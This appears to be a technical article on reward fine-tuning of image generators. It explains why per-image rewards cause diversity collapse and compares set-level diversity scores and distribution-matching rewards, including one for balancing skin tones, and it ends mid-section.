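# Diversity bonuses and set-level rewards in the fine-tuning of image generators

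## How image generators are tuned with rewards, and why their outputs grow alike

A text-to-image generator is a neural network that turns a written prompt and a random starting point, the seed, into a picture. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, it learns to imitate a very large collection of captioned images. Pretrained generators miscount objects and garble lettering, and many of their pictures don't appeal to people, so developers often add a second stage, reward fine-tuning, in which a scoring function grades the generator's pictures and further training raises the grades. Two common scorers, PickScore and ImageReward, are neural networks trained on people's judgments of generated pictures.

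Reward fine-tuning has a well-known side effect called diversity collapse. A model that gave ten different pictures of an elephant from ten seeds will, after enough fine-tuning, give nearly the same elephant each time, in the same pose and from the same angle. This is a problem for people who use a generator to look at options, as in advertising or game design.

One family of remedies, mostly from 2024 onwards, changes the reward. A per-image reward depends on one picture and its prompt, but a set-level reward depends on several pictures, so it can include a diversity bonus, a term that increases with the variety among them. Researchers disagree about whether to reward variety or instead keep the model close to its pretrained state. Those who reward variety disagree about what counts as variety and which picture in a set should get the credit.

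### From noise to a picture

Most of the generators in question are diffusion models or flow models. Both start from pure random noise and remove it in steps. To train a diffusion model, developers add Gaussian noise to real images, a little at a time, until nothing of the image is left, and they train a network to undo the damage. To make a new picture, the sampler draws an array of noise $x_T$ and applies the network again and again, which gives a chain $x_T, x_{T-1}, \dots, x_0$ that ends in the picture. With most popular samplers each step is partly random. The network predicts a mean $\mu_\theta$ for the next array from the current array, the prompt $c$ and the step number, and the sampler adds fresh noise of a fixed size $\sigma_t$:

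$$p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c) = \mathcal{N}(\mu_\theta(x_t, c, t),\ \sigma_t^2 I)$$

A flow model takes a straighter path between noise and image. Training blends an image $x_0$ with noise $x_1$ in varying proportions, $x_t = (1-t)x_0 + t x_1$, and the network learns the velocity $x_1 - x_0$ from image to noise. Generation starts at the noise and follows the velocity backwards. Only the starting noise is random, which makes reinforcement learning difficult because it works by trying variations and keeping what scores well. In *Flow-GRPO*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) replaced the deterministic path with a random one that has the same distribution of arrays at every moment, so each step is Gaussian again. They also found that rough images are good enough to learn from. For the flow model Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, they used 10 steps per image in training and the usual 40 afterwards.

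### A single score at the end of the chain

Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) introduced the standard way of applying reinforcement learning to such a chain in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*. They treat each denoising step as a decision. The state is the prompt, the step number and the current noisy array. The action is the next, slightly cleaner array, and the policy (the rule that gives each action its probability) is the Gaussian above. The reward is zero at every step except the last, where it is the finished picture's score $r(x_0, c)$.

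The reason for this detour is that nobody can compute the probability of a finished picture exactly, since a great many different chains could lead to it. The probability of a single step is just a Gaussian density. With exact step probabilities in hand, the gradient of the expected reward $J$ with respect to the network's parameters $\theta$ is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\, r(x_0, c) \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c) \Big]$$

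Policy gradient training runs the sampler, scores the picture, and then makes every sampling step that produced it more likely in proportion to the score. For a Gaussian step, this moves the predicted mean towards the value that was sampled. The scorer can be any black box. One of the rewards Black and colleagues tried was the picture's file size after JPEG compression, which no prompt could have controlled.

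Raw scores make poor multipliers, though. If they are all positive, the formula raises the probability of bad pictures too, just less than that of good ones. Practitioners therefore subtract a baseline from each score and train on the difference, called the advantage. Black and colleagues used a running average for each prompt, which was feasible because they had at most 398 prompts. In *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues (2024) at Pinterest had about 1.5 million prompts and used the average of each training batch instead.

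Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method that came over from language models, takes its baseline from pictures made for the same prompt at the same moment. It generates a group of $G$ pictures and grades them on a curve:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Suppose the prompt is "an elephant" and the group has four pictures. Two show the animal from the front and score 1.0 each, and two show it from the side and score 0.9 each. The mean is 0.95 and the standard deviation is 0.05, so the front views get an advantage of +1 and the side views get −1. *Principled RL for Flow Matching Emerges from the Chunk-level Policy Optimization* (2025) notes that every step in a picture's chain then gets that picture's advantage, regardless of how much the step contributed. A clipping rule limits how far any one update can move the model.

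Dividing by the standard deviation can make small score differences count as much as large ones. If the side views had scored 0.99 instead of 0.9, the standard deviation would have been 0.005 and the advantages would still have been +1 and −1. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, call this an "illusory advantage". Scorers often give almost the same score to similar pictures of one prompt, and the paper shows that the size of the update is inversely proportional to the standard deviation. Training then responds at full strength to differences that may be only noise or bias in the scorer. In their runs, one scorer led to oversaturated pictures and another to unnaturally dark ones.

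### How a per-image reward narrows the output

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *DiverseGRPO*, give the most compact account of collapse. They sort the pictures that a model can produce for one prompt into $K$ visual modes, which may differ in composition, lighting or style, and write the model's distribution as a mixture of them:

$$\pi_\theta(x \mid c) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, \pi_\theta^k(x \mid c)$$

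Here $w_k$ is the share of pictures that fall in mode $k$. If $\bar r_k$ is the average reward in that mode, the expected reward is $\sum_k w_k \bar r_k$, and training shifts the shares according to

$$\frac{dw_k}{dt} = w_k \Big( \bar r_k - \sum_j w_j \bar r_j \Big)$$

This is the replicator equation, which biologists and game theorists use to describe selection in a population. A mode grows if its reward is above average and shrinks if it is below. As the better modes spread, the average rises and modes that were above it fall below, until only the mode with the highest average reward is left.

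The elephants make this concrete. Let the front view earn 1.0 and the side view 0.9, with half of the pictures in each mode at the start. The average is 0.95, so the front view grows at a rate of 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025 and the side view shrinks at the same rate. After one unit of training time the shares are roughly 0.525 and 0.475. With only two modes the equation has an exact solution, in which the ratio of front views to side views grows as $e^{0.1t}$:

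| Training time | Share of front views | Share of side views | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.950 |
| 10 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0.973 |
| 20 | 0.881 | 0.119 | 0.988 |
| 30 | 0.953 | 0.047 | 0.995 |
| 50 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.999 |

By time 30, side views have fallen from one picture in two to about one in twenty, and the average reward has risen by less than 5%. Nothing was wrong with the side views, which scored 90% as high as the other view. A person who asked for several elephants would probably have wanted some of them.

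A smaller gap between the two modes' scores slows the process without changing where it ends, and GRPO's normalisation can remove this delay. If every picture in a mode gets the same score, a large group has a standard deviation of $0.1\sqrt{w(1-w)}$, where $w$ is the share of front views. Dividing by it turns the two-mode equation into $dw/dt = \sqrt{w(1-w)}$. The gap of 0.1 cancels out, so a gap of 0.01 would eliminate the side view just as fast. In real groups, scores also vary within each mode, so the standard deviation doesn't shrink in proportion to the gap, and the gap cancels only partly.

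How literally to take the replicator equation is a fair question, since Liu and colleagues state it for image generators without deriving it. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, supply the missing conditions. Their subject is language models, but the algebra covers any mixture in which the modes themselves stay fixed and training moves only the shares. If a softmax sets the shares, $w_k \propto e^{\eta_k}$, then the replicator equation is exact for natural gradient ascent, a variant that corrects each step for how strongly the parameters affect the distribution. Ordinary gradient ascent gives

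$$\frac{d\eta_k}{dt} = w_k \Big( \bar r_k - \sum_j w_j \bar r_j \Big)$$

The extra factor $w_k$ makes common modes move faster than rare ones. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that the inferior modes still die out, but the timing can be very different. For example, if the better of the two elephant views starts with a share of 1%, its odds at first improve about fifty times more slowly than under the replicator equation.

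Under the replicator equation, two equally good modes keep their ratio forever, but under ordinary gradient ascent the mode that starts ahead pulls further ahead, as long as some worse mode remains to keep both above the average. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, describe the same self-reinforcing loop and conclude that a single outcome must end up with all the probability. Barzdukas and colleagues prove only that the lead keeps growing, and leave open whether the runner-up disappears.

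It is unclear which version is closer to a real image generator. According to *Wasserstein Flow Meets Replicator Dynamics* (2021), the update rule of proximal policy optimization (PPO), from which GRPO takes its clipping, has the replicator form in the continuous-time limit. This supports the replicator version. But a real network has no separate parameter for each mode's probability, and training changes what the modes look like as well as how often they appear. The equation seems to predict the direction of change more reliably than its speed.

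Small groups add a problem that these equations leave out. Once side views are down to 4.7% of the output, a group of four has about an 82% chance of containing none. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond the Dirac Delta* that the model learns only from pictures it currently produces, so a mode that has dropped out of the samples no longer generates any signal that could bring it back.

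Observations of tuned models fit this account. In *Flow-GRPO*, Liu and colleagues trained a model on PickScore with nothing to restrain it. Its outputs converged on one style, and different seeds gave nearly identical pictures. Measured image quality did not fall, so quality scores alone would not have revealed the loss of diversity.

### The KL penalty

The usual restraint is a KL penalty, which was already part of *DPOK* (2023), an early method for tuning text-to-image models with rewards. It charges the tuned model for moving away from a reference model, normally the pretrained one. The charge is proportional to the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta / \pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the pictures that the tuned model produces. It is zero when the two models agree, and it grows as the tuned model puts more probability on pictures that the reference model rarely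 makes. Training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x_0, c)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $\beta$ sets the price of departure. For a Gaussian step the divergence is easy to compute: it is the squared distance between the two models' predicted means, divided by twice the variance of the noise.

This objective has an exact solution, which Liu and colleagues, in *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, take as their starting point:

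$$\pi^*(x_0 \mid c) = \frac{1}{Z(c)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(x_0 \mid c)\, \exp\!\big(r(x_0, c)/\beta\big)$$

The constant $Z(c)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The reference model's probabilities remain in the formula as a factor, so a mode that was rare before tuning is still at a disadvantage. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the pull toward the reference model disappears and the optimum concentrates on the highest-scoring picture, provided no other picture ties with it.

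### Variety within a prompt, and what one picture cannot show

A training batch usually holds several pictures for each of many prompts, so "variety" can mean differences between prompts or differences among pictures for the same prompt. Collapse destroys the second kind. Even a fully collapsed model produces different pictures for an elephant and a teapot, because the prompts differ.

Measuring diversity across all the pictures in a batch can hide a loss of variety within each prompt. A batch of 8 prompts with 4 pictures each contains 496 pairs of pictures, but only 48 of those pairs share a prompt. If the model collapsed completely, so that each prompt gave four identical pictures, the average difference over all pairs would drop by less than 10% (assuming that two pictures of one prompt never differed more than two pictures of different prompts did). So a bonus meant to prevent collapse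 has to compare a picture with its siblings, the other pictures generated for the same prompt in the same training step.

No per-image reward can make that comparison. Let $f$ be any score that depends only on a picture and its prompt, such as a score for beauty, unusual camera angles, or side views of elephants. Its average over the model's output is $\sum_k w_k \bar f_k$, a weighted average over the modes, which cannot exceed the largest $\bar f_k$. Putting all the probability on the best mode therefore scores at least as well as any mixture. For example, a reward for unusual angles only leads the model to settle on one unusual angle.

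GRPO's advantages also fail to detect repetition. If all four elephants in a group are the same front view, each gets the maximum score of 1.0. Every score then equals the group mean, so the numerators in the formula are all zero, and nothing in the update discourages the repetition. Any one of those pictures would also have scored 1.0 among three side views. The KL penalty depends on the model's own probabilities as well as on the picture, so this argument doesn't apply to it, but it penalizes distance from the reference model without measuring whether the pictures differ from one another. Zhang and colleagues concluded early in 2024 that a reward meant to produce diverse outputs has to be calculated from the whole set. Since nobody can compute a model's full distribution, they estimated it from the pictures in each small training batch.

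## Turning the variety of a set of images into a number

A set-level reward needs a formula that takes several pictures and returns a number. Nearly all formulas in use start by comparing pictures in pairs. A vision network turns each picture into an embedding, a long vector of numbers, and a similarity function $k$ compares the vectors. Choosing the network is a separate and hard problem. The usual choice for $k$ is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. It is 1 for identical pictures and 0 for embeddings at right angles, and the distance between two pictures is $1-k$. For $n$ pictures, the similarities fill an $n \times n$ table, the similarity matrix $K$, with ones along its diagonal.

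The formulas differ in how they reduce this table to a number, and two small sets of elephant pictures are enough to distinguish most of them. Set A contains two identical front views and two identical side views, and the front and side views have zero similarity. Set B contains four different pictures, and every pair has a similarity of 1/3.

### Mean pairwise distance

The simplest score averages the distance over all pairs:

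$$D = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \big(1 - k(x_i, x_j)\big)$$

The average distance between pairs of images in a set estimates what ecologists call Rao's quadratic entropy, the expected distance between two random draws from a population. In *Steepest Guidance*, Takakura, Wachi and colleagues (2026) write the same quantity as $-\tfrac{1}{2}\iint k(y,y')\,\mu(dy)\,\mu(dy')$ for a model with output distribution $\mu$, and use it to steer a generator during sampling, without further training. Because $\mu$ appears twice in the integral, no average of per-image scores can reproduce this quantity.

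In set A, two of the six pairs are copies at distance 0 and the other four are at distance 1, so the mean distance is 4/6, or 0.67. In set B, all six pairs are at distance 2/3, so the mean is also 0.67. But someone who wanted four different elephants to choose from would get only two from set A.

With cosine similarity the tie has a simple explanation. If every embedding has length 1 and $\bar e$ is their average, the formula reduces to

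$$D = \frac{n}{n-1}\big(1 - \lVert \bar e \rVert^2\big)$$

The score depends on the set only through the length of its average vector, and very different sets can share the same length.

Mean distance can also give the worse of two sets a higher score. Suppose pictures vary only in viewing angle, from 0 (front view) to 1 (side view). If half of a large set sits at each end, two random pictures are at distance 0 or 1 with equal chance, and the mean is 0.5. If the set is spread evenly, the mean is only 1/3. Moving a picture in the even set from 0.75 towards 1 raises the mean, because three quarters of the other pictures are below 0.75 and the move takes it further from all of them. A generator trained on this score would therefore stop producing views from the middle of the range.

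Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, observed this with a language model trained to recommend a city to visit. With the quality reward alone, the model kept naming the same city. With a mean-distance bonus, two cities dominated its 100 sampled answers. A bonus based on a determinant, described below, gave the widest range of cities. This is a toy text task, but the geometry is the same for images.

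Mean distance can fail to reveal duplicates in real data too. In *The Vendi Score*, Friedman and Dieng (2022) compared molecule-generating programs using 2,500 molecules from each. One program, a hidden Markov model, ranked among the most diverse by mean dissimilarity, although its output contained clusters of identical or nearly identical molecules. The molecules in most pairs were dissimilar, and the copies made up too few of the pairs to lower the average much.

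### Nearest siblings and cluster sizes

One way to catch copies is to look only at each picture's closest sibling:

$$d_i = \min_{j \neq i} \big(1 - k(x_i, x_j)\big)$$

Every picture in set A scores 0 on this distance because it has a copy, and every picture in set B scores 0.67. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses the distance as a training signal for image generators, in groups of 24 images, and keeps mean pairwise distance for evaluation.

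The minimum depends only on an image's closest sibling, so it can undervalue rare views. Take a group of 24 elephant images with 23 identical front views and one side view. The side view scores 1 and the rest score 0, as they should. But if the group had a second, identical side view, both side views would score 0, the same as the front views. Real images are seldom exact copies, so the drop would be smaller, but a rare view still loses most of its score when a second image shares it.

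A score based on cluster sizes handles this case better. In *DiverseGRPO*, Liu and colleagues measure distances $d_{ij}$ with DreamSim, a network trained to match human judgments of visual similarity, and convert them to similarities with a Gaussian kernel:

$$A_{ij} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{d_{ij}^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The width $\sigma$ sets how far apart two pictures can be and still count as alike. Spectral clustering then treats the pictures as a network whose links have these strengths, gives each picture new coordinates taken from eigenvectors of the rescaled matrix, and groups the coordinates with the standard k-means algorithm. A picture in a cluster of $n_k$ out of $N$ receives

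$$E_i = \sqrt{N / n_k}$$

With 22 front views and two side views, each side view receives $\sqrt{12} \approx 3.46$ and each front view about 1.04. The square root narrows the gap between these values, which would otherwise be 12 and about 1.1.

This score depends on how many clusters the algorithm is set to find. Set A has two obvious clusters, which give every picture a score of 1.41. Set B has no obvious clusters, and its pictures score 1 each if the algorithm treats them as one cluster and 2 each if it treats them as four. The score also ignores distances once the clusters are formed. If the number of clusters is fixed at four, k-means will normally split even a nearly collapsed group into four based on trivial differences, and the members of the smallest cluster will get the highest score.

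### Determinants and volume

The determinant of the similarity matrix measures how much space the embeddings span together. For two pictures with similarity $s$ it is

$$\det K = 1 - s^2$$

which is the squared area of the parallelogram with the two unit-length embeddings as its sides. Embeddings at right angles make a square of area 1, and as they turn towards each other the parallelogram flattens. With three pictures the determinant is the squared volume of a slanted box, and with more it is the squared volume of the same kind of shape in higher dimensions.

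The idea of scoring sets this way comes from determinantal point processes, which first arose in quantum physics as descriptions of particles that repel one another. *Determinantal Point Processes for Machine Learning* (Kulesza and Taskar, 2012) is the standard introduction. A determinantal point process assigns a probability to each subset of a fixed collection, such as each page of results that an image search could draw from its images. The probability of drawing a subset $Y$ is proportional to $\det(L_Y)$, where $L_Y$ is the part of the similarity matrix for the items in $Y$. Including one item makes similar items less likely, so the process favours a page that covers several meanings of the query over one that repeats the most popular meaning.

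As a reward, the plain determinant is too severe. It is 16/27, or 0.59, for set B, but 0 for set A and for any other set that contains a single exact copy, however varied the rest of the set may be. Training normally uses the logarithm, which makes matters worse. Two pictures with similarity 0.9 have a log-determinant of −1.7, at 0.99 it is −3.9, and for exact copies it is minus infinity. Chen and colleagues found that these large negative values destabilised training and left only a narrow range of workable weights for the bonus. Their remedy is to add the identity matrix $I$, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere:

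$$\log\det(K + I) = \sum_{i=1}^n \log(1 + \lambda_i(K))$$

The $\lambda_i(K)$ are the eigenvalues of $K$, the amounts by which the matrix stretches space along its principal directions. Geometrically, adding $I$ gives each picture an extra dimension of its own, so even copies span a nonzero volume. Set A has eigenvalues 2, 2, 0 and 0 and scores $\log 9 \approx 2.20$. Set B has eigenvalues 2, 2/3, 2/3 and 2/3 and scores about 2.63.

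Chen and colleagues prove that the score lies between 0 and $n$. For embeddings of length 1 the range is narrower, from $\log(1+n)$ for identical pictures to $n \log 2$ for completely dissimilar ones. For four pictures, that is 1.61 to 2.77. In exchange for stability, the score penalizes copies less. Adding an exact copy to a single picture still raises the score by 0.41, compared with 0.69 for a completely different picture.

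Kazimi, Dunlop and Yanardag (2025), in *Diverse Video Generation with Determinantal Point Process-Guided Policy Optimization*, reward the same quantity but apply it to text. They train a language model to rewrite prompts for a video generator, without changing the generator. The reward for each new prompt is the amount by which it raises the log-determinant of a curated set of varied prompts, so a prompt that adds a new camera movement gets a higher reward than one that repeats a movement already in the set.

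### The Vendi score

Friedman and Dieng started from the way ecologists count species. A forest with two equally common species has an effective number of species of 2. If one of them is rare, the effective number falls towards 1. The usual formula is the exponential of the entropy of the species' shares. Pictures don't come sorted into species, so the Vendi score uses the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of $K/n$ in place of shares. They are never negative and they add up to 1:

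$$\text{VS} = \exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^n \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big)$$

The score is 1 when all $n$ pictures are identical and $n$ when all are completely dissimilar. For set A the eigenvalues are 1/2, 1/2, 0 and 0, as with two equally common species, so the score is 2. For set B they are 1/2, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/6, so the score is $\sqrt{12} \approx 3.46$.

The Vendi score also depends on whether features vary independently, as Friedman and Dieng show with coloured shapes. Suppose two elephant pictures have similarity 1 if they share both viewpoint and background, 0.5 if they share only one, and 0 if they share neither. Set C contains all four combinations of front or side view with savannah or river. Its mean pairwise distance is again 0.67, the same as for two copies of "front, savannah" and two of "side, river". But its eigenvalues are 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 0, which give a Vendi score of 2.83.

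| Score | Set A: two pairs of copies | Set B: similarity 1/3 throughout | Set C: all four combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean pairwise distance | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Distance to nearest sibling | 0 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Cluster-size score, two equal clusters | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| $\det K$ | 0 | 0.59 | 0 |
| $\log\det(K+I)$ | 2.20 | 2.63 | 2.48 |
| Vendi score | 2 | 3.46 | 2.83 |

The plain determinant is 0 for set C even though no two of its pictures match. The embeddings of "front, savannah" and "side, river" add up to the same vector as those of the other two pictures, so the four vectors span only three dimensions.

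*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) generalises the formula to a family with an adjustable order $q$:

$$\text{VS}_q = \Big(\sum_i \lambda_i^q\Big)^{1/(1-q)}$$

The original score is the limit as $q$ approaches 1. Small orders give more weight to rare items, and the paper recommends orders between 0.1 and 0.5 for measuring diversity. The cluster-size bonus averages $\sum_k \sqrt{n_k/N}$ over a group, and the square of that average is the effective number of clusters at order 1/2. For detecting duplicates, the paper recommends infinite order, where the score becomes 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue. This fails on these three small sets because the largest eigenvalue is 1/2 in each, so each scores 2 whether or not it contains copies. It may still work well on large samples.

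Most work uses the Vendi score for evaluation, though *VendiRL* (2025) uses it in reinforcement learning for agents that teach themselves varied skills. Friedman and Dieng warn that random noise can score very well, because noise images need not resemble one another. The same is true of every score described so far, so each needs a separate measure of quality.

### Scores that need a reference set

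Comparing the generated pictures with a reference set, such as real photographs of the same subject, makes noise unprofitable. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) does this with three average similarities. Let $x$ and $x'$ stand for generated pictures and $y$ and $y'$ for reference pictures:

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

The reward is the negative of this quantity. The first term falls as the generated pictures become less alike, so it rewards variety just as mean pairwise distance does. The middle term is constant, and the last term rewards resemblance to the reference pictures.

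If two pictures have similarity 1 when they show the same view and 0 otherwise, the formula reduces to $\sum_k (p_k - q_k)^2$, where $p_k$ and $q_k$ are the shares of view $k$ in the generated and reference sets. If half the reference elephants face the camera and half stand side-on, a generator that produces only front views has a squared discrepancy of 0.5, and one that matches the reference has 0. A generator that produces front, side, rear and overhead views equally often has 0.25, so it loses reward for being more varied than the reference.

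Recall measures how much of the reference set the generated pictures cover. Each generated picture is the centre of a ball that reaches its $m$-th nearest neighbour among the other generated pictures, and recall is the fraction of reference pictures that fall inside at least one ball. In a small group, the radii are erratic. With $m = 1$, every ball in set A has radius zero and recall is 0 for any reference set. An outlier can inflate recall because its ball is large. If five pictures lie at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10 along a line, again with $m = 1$, the ball around the last one has radius 7 and covers everything between 3 and 17.

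Miao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Diffusion Models Towards Diverse Image Generation with Reinforcement Learning*, tested how well such scores pick out varied sets. They generated 100,000 pictures in batches of ten, with one subject per batch, and scored all 252 ways of choosing five pictures from each batch. They pooled the best-scoring five from each batch into one collection of 50,000 pictures and the worst-scoring five into another. Besides MMD and recall, they tested a score based on Gaussian processes, labelled "mutual information" in the table. The Fréchet Inception distance (FID) measures how far a collection is from real pictures, and lower is better.

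| Score used to choose the fives | Recall of best fives (%) | Recall of worst fives (%) | FID of best fives | FID of worst fives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 47.66 | 27.69 | 6.22 | 14.94 |
| Mutual information | 45.31 | 31.24 | 6.81 | 10.32 |
| Recall | 44.07 | 36.12 | 7.20 | 9.22 |

Without any selection, recall was 40.22% and FID was 8.10. Choosing sets of five images by MMD raised the recall of the whole collection more than choosing them by recall did, so coverage by five images is evidently a poor guide to coverage by 50,000. The paper reports 47.66 and 45.31 again as results of a separate fine-tuning experiment, so one pair may be a copying error, but the three scores rank in the same order by FID.

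### Cost, group size and kernel width

All of these formulas take little computation for a training group. Five pictures have 10 pairs, and 24 pictures have 276. Computing determinants or eigenvalues for $n$ pictures takes a small constant times $n^3$ operations, and $n^3$ is under 14,000 for 24 pictures. Passing each picture through the vision network takes far more computation, and generating it usually takes more still. Scores that use a reference set also need its embeddings, but these can be stored and reused.

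Small groups are a bigger problem than computing time. If a healthy model produces identical front views half the time and identical side views the other half, one in sixteen groups of five will show a single view by chance, and every score will wrongly indicate a complete collapse. This practically never happens in a group of 24. Miao and colleagues trained with sets of only five or six pictures.

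Mean pairwise distance is correct on average at any group size (0.5 for this model), as long as it leaves out each picture's comparison with itself. The Vendi score is too low on average in small groups. This model has two equally common views, so its score should be 2, but the average is about 1.80 in groups of five and 1.96 in groups of 24. The shortfall grows with more views, since five pictures cannot score above 5. MMD penalizes even a perfect model for sampling noise if its averages include self-comparisons. In the two-view example, this penalty averages about 0.1 in groups of five and 0.02 in groups of 24, while the penalty for total collapse is 0.5.

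Nearest-sibling distance shrinks as a group grows, because more images share the same space. If the images vary along one dimension, increasing the group from 5 to 24 images cuts the typical distance roughly fivefold. If they vary along ten independent dimensions, the distance falls by only about 15%. A bonus weight that suits one group size may therefore be wrong for another.

The width of a Gaussian kernel can change the result even more than the choice of formula. Take two pairs of near-copies, with a distance of 0.05 within each pair and 0.5 between the pairs. The mean distance in the table uses one minus the Gaussian similarity:

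| Width $\sigma$ | Mean distance | $\log\det(K+I)$ | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 2.77 | 4.00 |
| 0.15 | 0.68 | 2.27 | 2.26 |
| 1 | 0.08 | 1.77 | 1.26 |

At the narrowest width, images with even tiny differences count as completely different, and all three scores reach their maximum, so further variety cannot raise them. At the widest, the front and side views count as almost the same. Only the middle width gives roughly the answer a person would give, that there are two kinds of picture.

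Cosine similarity has no width to set, but its scale may not suit the pictures. He and colleagues report a mean cosine distance of about 0.22 between pictures of one prompt from the untuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, and about 0.16 after unrestrained tuning on a test of object counts and positions. For a set of 24 pictures, the Vendi score can be at most 3.2 when the mean distance is 0.22, and about 2.5 when it is 0.16. The limits for the untuned and collapsed models therefore differ by less than one effective picture out of 24.

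## The case for rewarding a match to a chosen distribution

Suppose a generator gives every dentist light skin but varies the room, the camera angle and the clothes. A general-purpose distance score may still be high, because embeddings reflect rooms and angles as well as people. If changing the room is the easiest way to increase the distances, a bonus based on them will make the rooms more varied and leave the dentists' skin tone unchanged.

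The first set-level rewards for image generators, both from 2024, avoided this by starting with a target distribution. Their rationale is that most differences between images don't matter to anyone, and some, such as noise, are defects, so a developer should decide which differences matter and in what proportions, and reward only those. The reward also reaches its maximum once the proportions are right, whereas a distance bonus can keep increasing as the images get further apart.

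### A uniform target for skin tone

Zhang and colleagues wanted Stable Diffusion 2 to show people with a wider range of skin tones. Their system generated 16 pictures for each prompt, and a classifier sorted them into four classes from dark to light. If $p_a$ is the share of pictures in class $a$, the reward is

$$R = -\sqrt{\sum_{a=1}^{4} \left(p_a - \tfrac{1}{4}\right)^2}$$

The square root is the distance from equal shares, a common measure of bias called statistical parity. Lower values are better. If all 16 people fall in one class, the distance is $\sqrt{0.75^2 + 3 \times 0.25^2} \approx 0.87$. Counts of 8-8-0-0 give 0.50, counts of 10-2-2-2 give 0.43, and 4-4-4-4 gives 0. All 16 pictures share the resulting reward. Even a perfectly balanced model would rarely produce exactly four of each, and its distance would average about 0.2 by chance.

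To create training prompts, the team ran a captioning program on 240 million pictures of people from Pinterest and removed captions that mentioned race or ethnicity. Each training step used 128 prompts and 2,048 pictures generated from them. The parity distance fell from 0.556 to 0.453 on a test with 100 occupations (such as "a portrait of a police officer") and from 0.576 to 0.498 on 200 prompts that describe people with random objects.

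These improvements are modest. If one skin tone dominates and the other three share the rest equally, a distance of 0.556 means the dominant tone appears in 73% of the pictures, and 0.453 means 64%. RAFT, a simpler method that fine-tunes the model on its own highest-scoring pictures, reached 0.464 on the occupations, though its pictures were oversaturated and less realistic.

A comparison of models trained on different rewards is a better argument for the approach. The object score is a detector's average confidence that the objects in the prompt are present.

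| Training reward | ImageReward (higher is better) | Object score (higher is better) | Parity distance (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.273 | 0.098 | 0.567 |
| ImageReward only | 0.783 | 0.114 | 0.659 |
| Object score only | 0.304 | 0.226 | 0.575 |
| Skin tone only | 0.093 | 0.076 | 0.479 |
| All three | 0.701 | 0.182 | 0.499 |

Training on ImageReward alone made the skin tones less balanced, with the distance rising from 0.567 to 0.659. That is equivalent to one dominant tone's share rising from 74% to 82%. So skin tone can change during training even when a developer leaves it out of the reward.

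*Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) offers a likely explanation. The researchers kept several generators fixed and adjusted only the starting noise to raise a picture's score, using prompts that did not mention race. When the score came from ImageReward or HPS, another preference scorer, a classifier labelled the people as White in more than 80% of the pictures that had shown Black people before the adjustment. The generators themselves did not change, so the figure doesn't apply directly to fine-tuning, but the shift is in the same direction as in Zhang and colleagues' result. It also fits the replicator equation, under which a small preference in the scorer is enough to eliminate the less preferred group from the pictures.

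Training with skin tone as the only reward also lowered ImageReward from 0.273 to 0.093 and the object score from 0.098 to 0.076, even though it included the original denoising objective, which keeps the model near its pretrained state. The skin-tone reward depends only on the four counts, so an ugly picture contributes as much to it as a good one.

The joint model, trained by alternating among all three rewards, avoided most of these losses. Zhang and colleagues say it achieves over 80% of each specialised model's performance, a figure based on raw scores. The joint model kept 84% of the specialist's improvement over the untuned model for ImageReward, 66% for objects and 77% for skin tone. This is still a good trade-off, since the joint model beats the untuned one on all three measures.

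### Targets given as example pictures

A classifier can only count categories that someone has trained it to recognise. In a paper at the 2024 CVPR computer-vision conference, Miao and colleagues let the developer supply example pictures instead. To get equal numbers of people with and without glasses, for instance, they took 25 photographs of each from CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, and rewarded the generator for matching the 50 photographs as a set.

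One of their rewards is the negative of the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). The other treats the embeddings as a Gaussian process, a statistical model in which similar items have correlated values, and estimates the mutual information between the generated set and the reference set. Let $K_g$ be the similarity matrix of the generated pictures and $K_{g,r}$ the matrix of the generated and reference pictures together. Then the reward is

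$$R_{\text{MI}} = \log \frac{\det K_g}{\det K_{g,r}}$$

For one generated picture and one reference picture with similarity $s$, this equals $-\log(1 - s^2)$, which is 0.29 at a similarity of 0.5 and 1.66 at 0.9. Suppose there are two dissimilar references, a front view and a side view of an elephant. Two nearly identical pictures that each have similarity 0.9 to the front view score about 1.66 together, because the second adds almost nothing to the first. If one picture has similarity 0.9 to the front view and the other has similarity 0.9 to the side view, they score 3.32 together. The reward therefore measures how much of the reference set the generated pictures cover. In training, each picture's reward was its marginal contribution to the set's score.

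Miao and colleagues first tuned a generator that makes small pictures of a requested ImageNet class, such as "goldfinch". Such generators have a guidance setting that pushes pictures towards typical examples of the class, which improves quality but reduces variety. The researchers used 100 classes, with 50 reference photographs per class and five generated pictures in each set. Precision in the table below is the percentage of generated pictures that fall within the range of the real ones.

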